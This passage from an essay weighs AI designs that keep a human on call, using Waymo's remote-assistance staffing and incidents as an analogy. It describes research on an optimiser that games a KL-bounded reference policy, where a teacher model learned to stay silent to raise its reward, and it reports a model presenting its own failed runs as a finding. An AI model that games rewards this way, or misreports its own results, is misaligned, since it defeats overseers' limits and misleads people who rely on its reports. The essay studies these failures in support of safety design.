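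Waymo measures agents on correctness and speed, retrains them every six months, and withdraws an agent's certificate immediately after a mistake. Tired agents can log out, and the system passes their work to someone else. Aurora's staff work 12-hour day or night shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. None of the companies gave Markey an error rate for its staff's answers, so there is no way to tell which arrangement works better.

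### Less than a dollar a ride

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the figures needed for a rough costing. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week.

That is about 43 cars per agent. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so each agent-hour supported about 34 rides and 340 miles. If an agent-hour costs $30, a guess that includes overheads, remote assistance costs about 88 cents a ride, or 9 cents a mile, and about $18 million a year in total. If each agent works 1,750 hours a year, Waymo would need about 350 people to keep 70 on duty.

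The figure of 43 overstates how many cars each agent supports, because not every car is on the road at once. Four million miles a week is about 1,330 miles per car. At an assumed average of 15 miles an hour, including stops, a car would be driving for 89 of the week's 168 hours. On average, about 1,600 cars would then be on the road, or 23 per agent, with more at busy times.

The $30 figure could easily be wrong, since wages in the Philippines are much lower than in Michigan. It also leaves out the crews who collect stranded cars and the separate staff who talk to passengers. Even at $60, the cost would be under $2 a ride.

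Remote assistance is cheap because many cars share the same staff. A company with a single car, giving the fleet's average of 133 rides a week, would pay $5,040 a week to staff one seat around the clock, or about $38 a ride. Keeping a person on call can therefore be affordable when thousands of machines share the staff and any trained person can assist any machine.

### Most of the delay is the person

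Network delay is the time a message takes to travel one way between the car and the agent. The figures below come from the companies' letters and from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which also drew on later correspondence.

| Company | One-way network delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 (median) |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 (median) |
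| May Mobility | 100 to 140 usually, 500 at worst |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from car to agent, 80 from agent to car |
| Zoox | 333 at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | not given |

Markey's staff worry about the gap between Waymo's two figures. They cite research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but they know of no research or federal standard that sets a delay limit for remote advice.

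The extra delay hardly matters for advice, because a message to the Philippines and back takes only 0.2 seconds longer than one to an American centre, while the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, according to McNamara. Nearly all of that time must go to queueing, reading and deciding. A firm that wants faster answers should therefore consider changing its staffing and screens before it moves its staff closer to the cars.

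"A matter of seconds" is also only an average. Markey had asked for the worst case too, but McNamara didn't give it, although Waymo had had a very bad case two months earlier.

### An evening of simultaneous questions

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across the city. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that about 130,000 customers were without power at the peak. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from an agent before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

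Waymo (2026) gave the fullest timeline in its answers to California's utilities regulator. Some signals had failed by noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above the usual volume, and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions where the signals were out, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. Waymo doesn't explain why the surge came so late, but the sun set shortly before five that day, so darkness or evening traffic may have contributed.

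Between noon and eleven at night, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest, people had to collect the car. The count includes ordinary delays in heavy traffic, so it doesn't measure the backlog alone. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its account of a city hearing in March, but that figure is almost certainly the number of stops, not cars.

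Officials told the hearing that Waymo's cars had delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout. The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and in one case waited 53 minutes for someone to answer.

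A blackout can quickly exhaust the pool of agents. As a rough example, suppose 500 cars are in the dark area at once, each sends one question every three minutes, and an agent takes 30 seconds to answer each question. That is about 167 questions a minute, enough to keep 83 agents constantly busy, while Waymo had about 70 on duty worldwide in February.

Delays may have depended on the order in which requests were answered as well as on how many were answered. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law professor, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the car at the front of a line is waiting for an answer, answering the cars behind it first does not get them moving. The standard queueing formulas do not account for this. Smith also suspected that the industry's systems for sorting requests were inadequate, and warned that a poor system can produce far longer delays than the shortage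 of staff would by itself.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that the company responded well once the city told it about the problem, but should have acted sooner.

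### What Waymo changed

Waymo has since added an internal alert that goes off when questions about dead signals spike. Staff can also now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there can attribute dark signals to a power cut. Waymo wrote in its filing that it expects this to reduce the number of requests during power cuts. It also told the city that it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a way to rank urgent problems. Supervisors asked when it would have enough capacity to respond faster, but its representatives declined to answer.

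The main remedy was therefore for the cars to ask for help less often. This can be reasonable when a car has better evidence. A car that knows about a blackout can be more confident that a dark signal is really out of order, much as a new fact can bring an imitator's models into agreement. Raising α would also reduce the number of requests, but it would do so by excluding the models that disagree, which is a bad reason to stop asking.

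Waymo's account contains some of each. It introduced the confirmation checks early on "out of an abundance of caution", and after the blackout it said it was refining them "to match our current scale". A larger fleet makes the checks more expensive, but it doesn't affect how certain a particular car should be about a particular junction. Waymo may well have been right that most of the checks were unnecessary, since its cars had crossed thousands of dark signals without trouble. Outsiders can't judge, because nobody has published how often an agent's answer stopped a car from making a mistake.

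Zoox, a rival, describes another way to relieve the staff. It monitors how busy they are and, if necessary, brings in more people or takes robotaxis out of service. This keeps the checks in place but loses fares, and in a sudden blackout it could work only if the cars already on the road could park without help.

### Is a stopped car a safe car?

Most of the companies that replied to Markey say their vehicles stop somewhere safe if no human responds or the connection is lost. Aurora has the clearest rule, which is that its trucks must remain safe if, for any reason, nobody responds to a request, for instance by pulling off the motorway. Motional's cars come to a controlled stop before they ask for help. Waymo's cars can look for a place to pull over if they lose their connection.

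On 20 December, though, the connection worked but the answers came late, so some cars waited where they were. Earlier that year, Smith had asked what a Waymo car does while it waits. He argued that the engineering standard's label for a car that needs no human driver fits if the car carries on safely or reaches a safe place, but that a lower label may be more appropriate if it pauses in a lane of traffic where no human driver would.

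The blackout adds a problem that no single car can detect. One car waiting three minutes at a junction is a nuisance, but hundreds waiting on the same evening can trap an ambulance. Stopping was safe for each car and its passengers but less safe for the city. This is a small version of Christiano's worry that many systems might all stop and defer at once. The disruption lasted hours rather than days because nearly all the stopped cars eventually drove on by themselves and Waymo could send people to collect the rest.

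### A wrong answer in Austin

The blackout made answers late. Three weeks later, an agent answered a car in Texas promptly enough but got the answer wrong.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop on that road. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth human driver passed, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the driver behind followed.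 Nobody was hurt.

The car's ability to reject advice did not help here. A car can check a suggested route against its own sensors and reject one that would hit a cyclist. But this car had requested help with the fact it was uncertain about, so it had much less to check the answer against.

It did have its own doubt. Suppose that the software put the chance of active signals at 90% when it stopped, and that agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

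(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 8%.

A one-in-twelve chance of driving past children boarding a bus is a good reason to wait a little longer or ask a second agent. If the software had put the chance at 50% before the agent replied, the same answer would have reduced it to 1%. The board hasn't yet explained why the agent gave that answer or how the car weighed it.

Markey's staff reasonably cite the case as evidence against the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. They also wonder whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated image. Both seem less likely because the agent was in Michigan, where the usual network delay is 150 milliseconds, and the bus's signals were active throughout.

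The agent's mistake was part of a longer series of incidents. The Austin school district had counted about two dozen by January, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Waymo replied that none had involved a collision and that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, describes a separate software fault. Cars that had stopped for a bus would set off again while its signals were still on. Waymo had already updated all the affected cars, so the car in Austin presumably had the new software when it stopped, requested help and acted on the agent's answer.

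The update doesn't seem to have solved the problem. In March, another Waymo car illegally passed a school bus in Austin (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*). On 9 November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo responded that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). It isn't clear how many of the other cases involved an agent's answer. The safety board's final report may settle that, but Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected it to take one to two years.

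### The number that nobody will give

Markey asked all seven companies how often their cars request help, and none would tell him. Several called the figure a trade secret. McNamara added that the raw number of requests isn't material to judging the software, because the cars resolve so many by themselves. But Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing, so the number does affect labor costs.

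The staffing figures give only a rough upper limit on the rate of answers. If an answer takes 30 seconds and agents are busy half the time, each agent gives 60 answers an hour, which works out to nearly two per ride, or one every six miles. The real rate could be a tenth of that if agents are kept mostly idle to handle surges. It could also be higher if most answers take only a few seconds.

The companies' disclosures suggest that their cars need help less often over time. According to McNamara, requests per mile have fallen materially, and Waymo expects to adjust its staffing as they fall further. Motional reports that help with unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and makes up about 6% now. But this change in share doesn't show how the total number of requests changed. Suppose there were 100 requests in 2022, 10 of them for other reasons. If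 those other requests stayed at 10, the total has fallen to about 11. If the total is still 100, other requests have risen to 94.

A falling request rate may tempt Waymo to assign more cars to each agent. Its fleet had grown to roughly 3,900 cars by November, if St-Pierre is right that the 2,895 under investigation are about three quarters of it. A Claims Journal headline mentions reported plans for 20,000. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty. If requests per car fell by 85%, the original 70 could handle an ordinary day, but in the next blackout each would have nearly 290 cars to cover.

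### Rules on cars per operator

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. Markey asked the road-safety regulator to investigate, and told Axios that he was working on a bill (*Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*). He had apparently not introduced it by early December 2026. A separate bill that Representative Kevin Mullin introduced in July would set national standards to keep driverless cars from obstructing emergency services, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

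The District of Columbia may go further with a revised bill from November that would let the city set ratios of remote operators to cars, limit the operators' hours and require them to hold a driving licence (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). In trial guidelines in 2023, China's transport ministry set a minimum of one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis, though it may have revised the guidelines since.

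Requiring one agent for every three cars would greatly increase costs. For Waymo's whole fleet in February, it would have meant 1,000 agents on duty and a cost of about $12.60 a ride, at the same assumed wage. If the rule counted only the 1,600 or so cars on the road, it would have meant about 530 agents and about $6.70 a ride. The 500 cars in the blackout example would have had 167 agents, twice as many as they needed, but on an ordinary day most agents would have very little to do.

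A staff-to-car ratio is easy to inspect, but it doesn't account for how often the cars need help. A regulator could instead require a company to answer, say, 95% of requests within 30 seconds during a simulated blackout, and let the company decide whether to add staff, run fewer cars or improve its software. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who has written on robotaxi regulation with Smith, wants regulators to make companies take part in simulated emergencies, according to Smart Cities Dive.

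### Advisers rather than demonstrators

Waymo's remote agents supply a missing fact or suggest a route, and the software does the driving. Waymo doesn't want its cars to drive as the agents would, so a large pool of strangers can take turns. Everyone in the pool should give the same answer about whether the bus's lights are flashing. A supervisor can replay the video and mark an agent wrong, which makes carelessness or drift much easier to catch. There is no such check on the travel agent's choice of restaurant. Waymo's 88 cents is therefore a fair guide only for imitators whose questions have answers that any trained person would agree on.

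A demonstrator's mistake can also spread further than a remote agent's. The agent's "No" in Austin sent only one car past a school bus, whereas an imitator that asks for help would also take a demonstrator's "No" as evidence about how she treats school buses in general. Mistakes can spread this way in driverless cars too. Motional uses plans that its staff have reviewed as training data, so that its cars will need less help.

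Finally, a car that gets no answer can usually stop, and the company can send someone to fetch it. An imitator likewise needs an action it can safely take while it waits for the demonstrator. Its designers would have to check that this action stays harmless when every copy takes it at the same time.

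## Market evidence: can a system with a human on call compete with an autonomous one?

Waymo can afford its remote staff, at roughly 88 cents a ride, partly because a human taxi driver costs much more. An imitator that asks a human for help would face cheaper competitors, since software can make many office decisions for a few cents each without calling anyone. The demonstrator would therefore have to add something that customers or insurers will pay for, or that the law requires.

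### Two tests

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, split competitiveness into two parts in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Training competitiveness is whether developers can produce the system at a cost comparable to other methods. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI for. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a proposal lacks training competitiveness if it is significantly harder to carry out than the alternatives, and lacks performance competitiveness if other AI systems would easily outcompete it.

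The asking imitator fails the training test for now, because nobody knows how to build a general version at any price. Even with a workable approximation, the two tests would be awkward to apply, because they assume training ends before the product is deployed. The imitator keeps learning after deployment, so the demonstrator's wages are both a training cost and a running cost. It is easier to compare the finished systems on speed, price and quality.

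### Speed and price

Asking a human about even a small share of decisions can delay most long jobs. Suppose that software takes ten seconds per decision and a job consists of 100 decisions in a row. An autonomous program finishes in about 17 minutes. An imitator that asks about 1% of decisions has a 63% chance of having to ask at least once. If each answer takes ten minutes, the average job lasts about 27 minutes. If the demonstrator answers only during office hours, a job that starts in the evening will probably finish the next day.

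Some customers pay a lot for speed. Anthropic sells a version of Claude Fable 5.2 that runs 2.5 times as fast for twice the price (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). The standard price is $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. A decision that requires 5,000 tokens of client history and 500 tokens of output costs six cents at the standard price.

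The imitator has to consult many models. The table assumes ten, each at the price of Fable 5.2, and assumes that one on-call position, staffed around the clock for $1,200 a day, can handle all the questions.

| Decisions per day | One model, no human | Ten models | Ten models and the seat | Ratio to one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $60 | $600 | $1,800 | 30 |
| 10,000 | $600 | $6,000 | $7,200 | 12 |
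| 100,000 | $6,000 | $60,000 | $61,200 | 10 |

The human is the largest expense for a small firm, but a large one would spend far more on the extra models. This balance is changing because, as Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any earlier transformative technology. If computing became ten times cheaper, a firm with 1,000 decisions a day would pay $6 for the autonomous program and $1,260 for the imitator, a ratio of 210, but the difference between the two bills would shrink from $1,740 a day to $1,254. A customer buying protection against a costly mistake should care less about the ratio than about the difference, which is about $1.25 a decision.

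### The ceiling on a copy

An imitator can work faster than the demonstrator and serve more clients, but it copies her mistakes too, so its judgement is no better than hers.

The ceiling is less restrictive if the firm chooses its demonstrator well. One outstanding travel agent could be the demonstrator for a product used by a thousand agencies with average staff, and the product would then outperform most of the people it replaced. The ceiling matters most in work where autonomous software already outperforms the best people.

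Cohen and colleagues tried to raise the ceiling in their 2024 paper by adding an optimiser, a program that pursues a reward. The imitator serves as its reference. For any course of action, the optimiser pays a cost that depends on how much likelier it makes that course than the imitator would:

cost = the average of ln(optimiser's probability ÷ imitator's probability),

where the average is over what the optimiser actually does. Statisticians call this the KL divergence and measure it in nats. If the optimiser always takes an action that the imitator would take once in 22,026 times, the cost is 10 nats. The designers set a total budget for the whole run.

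In 2024, AI companies already trained chatbots in roughly this way, with an ordinary predictive model as the reference and no person on call. Cohen and his co-authors prove that such a reference can fail. A predictor that averages over many hypotheses must give some probability to actions a person would never take, because it can't rule them out in an unfamiliar situation. The optimiser can wait for the first unfamiliar event that is simple to describe, then accept a one-time penalty for switching to a simple policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. The size of the penalty depends on how many bits it takes to describe the event and the goal, not on how well the people in the training data behaved. It grows only extremely slowly with more training data.

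They also looked for this in a real language model, Mixtral, which played a teacher chatting with a student. The reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive. An empty reply counted as neutral, which was better than the replies the teacher risked by talking. With a budget of 20 nats, the trained teacher learned to say nothing, and with 10 nats it said nothing part of the time. Another language model, asked to compare transcripts, preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat version 85% of the time and to the 20-nat version 89% of the time. The experiment had only seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded, and they acknowledge that today's systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full. But the trained teacher did stay within its measured budget while behaving in a way that few real teachers would.

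Their remedy is to replace the ordinary predictor with the asking imitator. As long as the correct model is in the set the imitator keeps, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A policy that stays within a given limit on divergence from the imitator therefore also stays within that limit for the demonstrator. Any chance of taking an action she would never take makes the divergence infinite, so no finite limit allows it.

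### How much better than the demonstrator?

The paper promises "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" but gives no way to reach the best possible performance. The formula shows roughly how large the gain can be. Suppose that half the restaurants the travel agent might choose would delight the client, and that the optimiser can predict which ones. Always choosing one of those uses ln 2, or 0.69 nats, a night. A budget of 10 nats is enough to do this for ten nights, with some left over. Spread across 1,000 nights, the same budget raises the share of delightful evenings only from 50% to 57%.

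Delighting the client on all 1,000 nights would take 693 nats, but a large budget weakens the protection. If an accident has a one-in-a-million chance of happening during the run when the demonstrator does everything, an optimiser whose reward happened to favour the accident could raise that chance to nearly 10% with one nat, or to about 76% with 10. Only the things the demonstrator would never do stay impossible. So the proposal suits jobs with a few absolute prohibitions better than jobs where safety means keeping ordinary accidents rare.

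The optimiser also needs a person on call, since it must stop or ask when no course of action fits the budget. The designers could score every interrupted run as zero, which would push the optimiser to act whenever its budget allowed. Cohen and colleagues list the occasional need for help among the proposal's main limitations, after the performance limit and the lack of a tractable approximation of the imitator. They hope the work will prompt "a major industry effort" to build one.

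### What the rivals can do

Autonomous systems have advanced considerably since then. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluation group METR that public models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires. METR measures a task's length by how long people take to do it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months on METR's original chart.

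A model usually counts as able to complete a task here if it succeeds 50% or 80% of the time, which is not good enough for work that nobody can undo. As a rough illustration, suppose a model has a 50% chance of finishing a 24-hour task and is equally likely to go wrong in each minute of the task. It would then have a 99% chance of finishing a 21-minute task and a 99.9% chance of finishing a task of about two minutes.

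The tasks on that chart also have answers that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from its own successes and failures, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America explains that the method is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at this kind of work too. Newer ones are "borderline above the bar" in designing evaluations, while those from a year ago were clearly below it.

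An imitator would have its best chance in that second kind of work, because it doesn't need a score, only somebody whose judgement is worth copying. The travel agent can't write down what makes a good recommendation, and a developer training a rival by trial and error would have to wait for clients to quit to find out that its recommendations were bad.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that test results greatly exaggerate what models can do in practice. He compares extrapolations of METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. His figures imply that models at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on work that would take a person about 12 minutes, and those at Google on work that would take about 9 minutes. The extrapolations for the same models give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Critics have replied that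 some of the tasks people set at work may be impossible for anyone, which would make the models look worse than they are. They also say that Anthropic's models may be well ahead. Even if Naam overstates the gap fivefold, a firm that judged a system by test scores would trust it with much longer jobs than it could handle.

### People who steer

The companies that build these systems still involve people in their own work. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that automation was taking over some parts of AI research at Google DeepMind, but that humans remained involved. It found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole. A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, named AI that helps build its successors as a major factor in the lab's recent progress and faster releases (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief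 credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both can be true, since an engineer who steers a capable program may get much more done.

The research group Epoch AI tried to automate its own staff's work by giving six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65% of the standards that apply to employees. A person would have had to revise or reject every piece of work. When one of the two, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment, it set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

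That mistake matters for any system that asks for help only when in doubt. Astra gave no sign of doubt, so it probably would not have contacted a colleague on call.

The results were similar in a second round in November, when none of six models met the staff standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). But Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered, so models will keep failing the tasks that remain. Before publishing the October results, it dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

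These firms show that customers will buy products that depend heavily on people. Anthropic's recent stock-market flotation was very successful, although its users still have to direct and correct its models. But a programmer who steers Claude is already working on a project she wants to finish and checks the work when she chooses, so nobody pays her to wait. A demonstrator has to wait until the system needs help, and her employer pays for that time. These firms' success is therefore weak evidence that companies will pay for a demonstrator's idle hours.

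### Products with people behind the machine

Several companies have offered services as automatic while people did much of the work, which is closer to having a human on call.

Facebook launched M, an assistant inside Messenger, in August 2015 for a small group of users in California. They could ask for almost anything, and contractors took over whatever the software couldn't handle. When Facebook announced in January 2018 that it was closing the service, The Verge quoted a source's estimate that automation had never gone above 30%. Alexandre Lebrun, who worked on M, had told MIT Technology Review that users began by asking about the weather, moved on to restaurants and eventually asked it to organise a wedding. The requests became harder even as the software learned. An asking imitator would face the same problem if good service attracted harder requests, because each new kind of request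 would bring new disagreements among its models.

Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In December 2023, Bloomberg reported, citing the company's filings, that workers in countries such as the Philippines helped with more than 70% of orders. With workers helping on that many orders, the system can't have saved much labor time, so most of the savings had to come from lower wages. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto had misled investors by claiming that the product eliminated the need for human order-takers.

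Amazon's Just Walk Out let shoppers leave a store without stopping at a till, while cameras and sensors tracked what they took. The Information reported that in 2022 people had to review about 700 of every 1,000 sales, compared with an internal target of 50. Amazon disputed this and said the reviewers mainly labelled data to improve the system. In April 2024 it announced that it would remove the technology from its larger US grocery stores in favour of trolleys that tally the shopping, but it kept selling Just Walk Out to other businesses. Human review may have contributed to the decision, but Amazon said it made the change because shoppers wanted to see their receipts and savings as they shopped.

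The newest case is NEO, a $20,000 humanoid home robot that 1X began taking orders for in October 2025. For chores that NEO can't yet do, an owner can book a session in which an employee sees through the robot's cameras and controls it remotely. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO, a person was controlling it during every chore she saw. 1X tells buyers about the remote operators and uses the sessions to train the robot, so the operator is a demonstrator in nearly the full sense. But owners book the sessions in advance, which spares 1X most of the cost of keeping operators on standby. Owners also have to accept a stranger looking around their home.

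In three of these cases, people reportedly handled or reviewed around 70% of the work or more. Presto and Amazon had promised something close to full automation, whereas Facebook had said from the start that people trained and supervised M. An imitator that asked a person about roughly 4% of its decisions, as in the travel-agency simulation, would rely on people far less. The companies behind all four products used people mainly because the software couldn't do the job, rather than to prevent rare disasters, so they had good reason to remove the people once it could.

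### The firm saves the wages and others bear the loss

A firm is most likely to dismiss the demonstrator when the software seems to manage without her. In the earlier break-even example, she was worth keeping because she cost $437,000 a year and prevented about $498,000 in losses, all of which would have fallen on the firm. If clients or bystanders bear half of those losses, she saves the firm only about $249,000. The firm then gains about $188,000 a year by dismissing her, although the firm, clients and bystanders together lose about $61,000.

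Very large losses distort the decision more. Suppose that without the demonstrator there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $10 billion disaster. Her presence is then worth up to $10 million a year to society. But a company with $100 million in assets can lose only that much before it goes bankrupt, so the same risk costs its owners about $100,000 a year, well below her wages. A manager who dismisses her also has a 99.5% chance of getting through the next five years without a disaster, which would make the decision look prudent.

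Competition makes this worse. If one agency dismisses its demonstrator and cuts its prices, clients will notice the lower prices long before the higher risk. Claude Code's change of default shows how quickly a company can drop a human check once it has evidence that the check is inconvenient and catches little. A firm with a demonstrator would learn that the demonstrator is inconvenient long before it learned anything about rare disasters.

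### Liability, insurance and oversight law

Liability can make the firm bear losses that now fall on others. New European Union rules on defective products, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software, including AI, and let injured people claim compensation without proving that the maker was negligent. The rules would give firms more reason to keep a demonstrator who prevents physical harm. They would do little for the travel agent's clients, because they don't cover purely financial losses. Under any liability rule, a company that has $100 million also can't pay $10 billion in damages.

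Compulsory insurance could deal with that gap. An insurer that covered the whole $10 billion would have to charge at least $10 million a year. If the demonstrator halved the risk, the insurer could cut the premium by $5 million, more than ten times her wages, and the firm would keep her for the discount. But the insurer would need evidence that she halves the risk, and nobody has the records to show it. Planted test cases would help provide that evidence only for known dangers. Insurers may also refuse the business, because copies of one imitator can fail on the same day and produce thousands of claims at once.

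A legal duty to keep a human involved would make the cost comparison unnecessary. The best-known example is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for most of these uses.

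Article 14 doesn't require anybody to choose the machine's actions. A monitor with a stop button or an approver who clicks "yes" could satisfy most of it, and people do worst in those roles. Unlike most rules, it mentions over-reliance, but people can be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it. A firm might therefore keep a person to satisfy the law and gain almost no safety.

Some American proposals, such as the District of Columbia's robotaxi bill, regulate staffing numbers instead. For an imitator, a fixed staffing ratio would remove the saving from dismissing the demonstrator, since every competitor would have to employ one. But a firm could still raise α until the imitator stopped asking her questions. To protect the design's guarantee, a regulator would also have to control α, which would require engineers who understood the system.

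### Where the design could win, and where it would lose

The obvious market for a system with a human on call is decisions that can wait, are expensive to get wrong, and can't be reversed. The possible loss from a mistake justifies paying the demonstrator high wages. But if there are few such decisions, the firm doesn't need an imitator. If there are ten a day and each takes five minutes, the demonstrator can make them all herself in under an hour.

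The imitator is more useful when nearly all of thousands of decisions are routine and nobody can tell in advance which ones are dangerous. Renewing prescriptions is a plausible example. Most requests are simple, patients can usually wait a few hours, and a bad renewal may do permanent harm that nobody connects with it for months. Such harm also makes it hard to train a rival system by trial and error.

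Suppose that a large clinic network gets 10,000 requests a day. If people handled them all, at a minute each and $50 an hour, the work would cost about $8,300 a day. An imitator that asked a demonstrator for help with about 4% of requests would need less than seven hours of human work, or $333. The demonstrator could do this in one ordinary shift, with no paid waiting. Running ten models at the price of Fable 5.2 would add $6,000, for a total of about $6,300. That is less than the human staff would cost, but far more than the $600 for one autonomous model. If computing became ten times cheaper, the imitator would cost about $930 and the autonomous model $60. The demonstrator and additional models would then cost an extra nine cents a request, which would be justified if even one request in a million would otherwise lead to a $100,000 injury claim.

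On these figures, the imitator does better here because the demonstrator can answer in batches and one trained clinician's standards are worth copying. The weakest assumption is the 4%, which comes from the travel-agency simulation. Real patients are much more varied than that simulation's three clients, who all want dinner.

The first argument against the design is that nobody can build it, while its autonomous rivals are on sale and improving every few months. A clinic could also pair an autonomous program with a second program that checks its decisions and sends the doubtful ones to a doctor. That would catch many unintentional mistakes for perhaps twice the price of one model, instead of ten times for the imitator. It would lack the imitator's protection against a model that behaves well for years and then makes one harmful choice. But buyers have never seen such a failure in a prescription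 service, so they will find it hard to justify paying for protection against one.

The market may also shrink before the design is ready. Epoch had its staff make charts until a model could usually make them, then gave the model much of that work. Other firms are likely to do the same, one task at a time, with whatever system first seems good enough.
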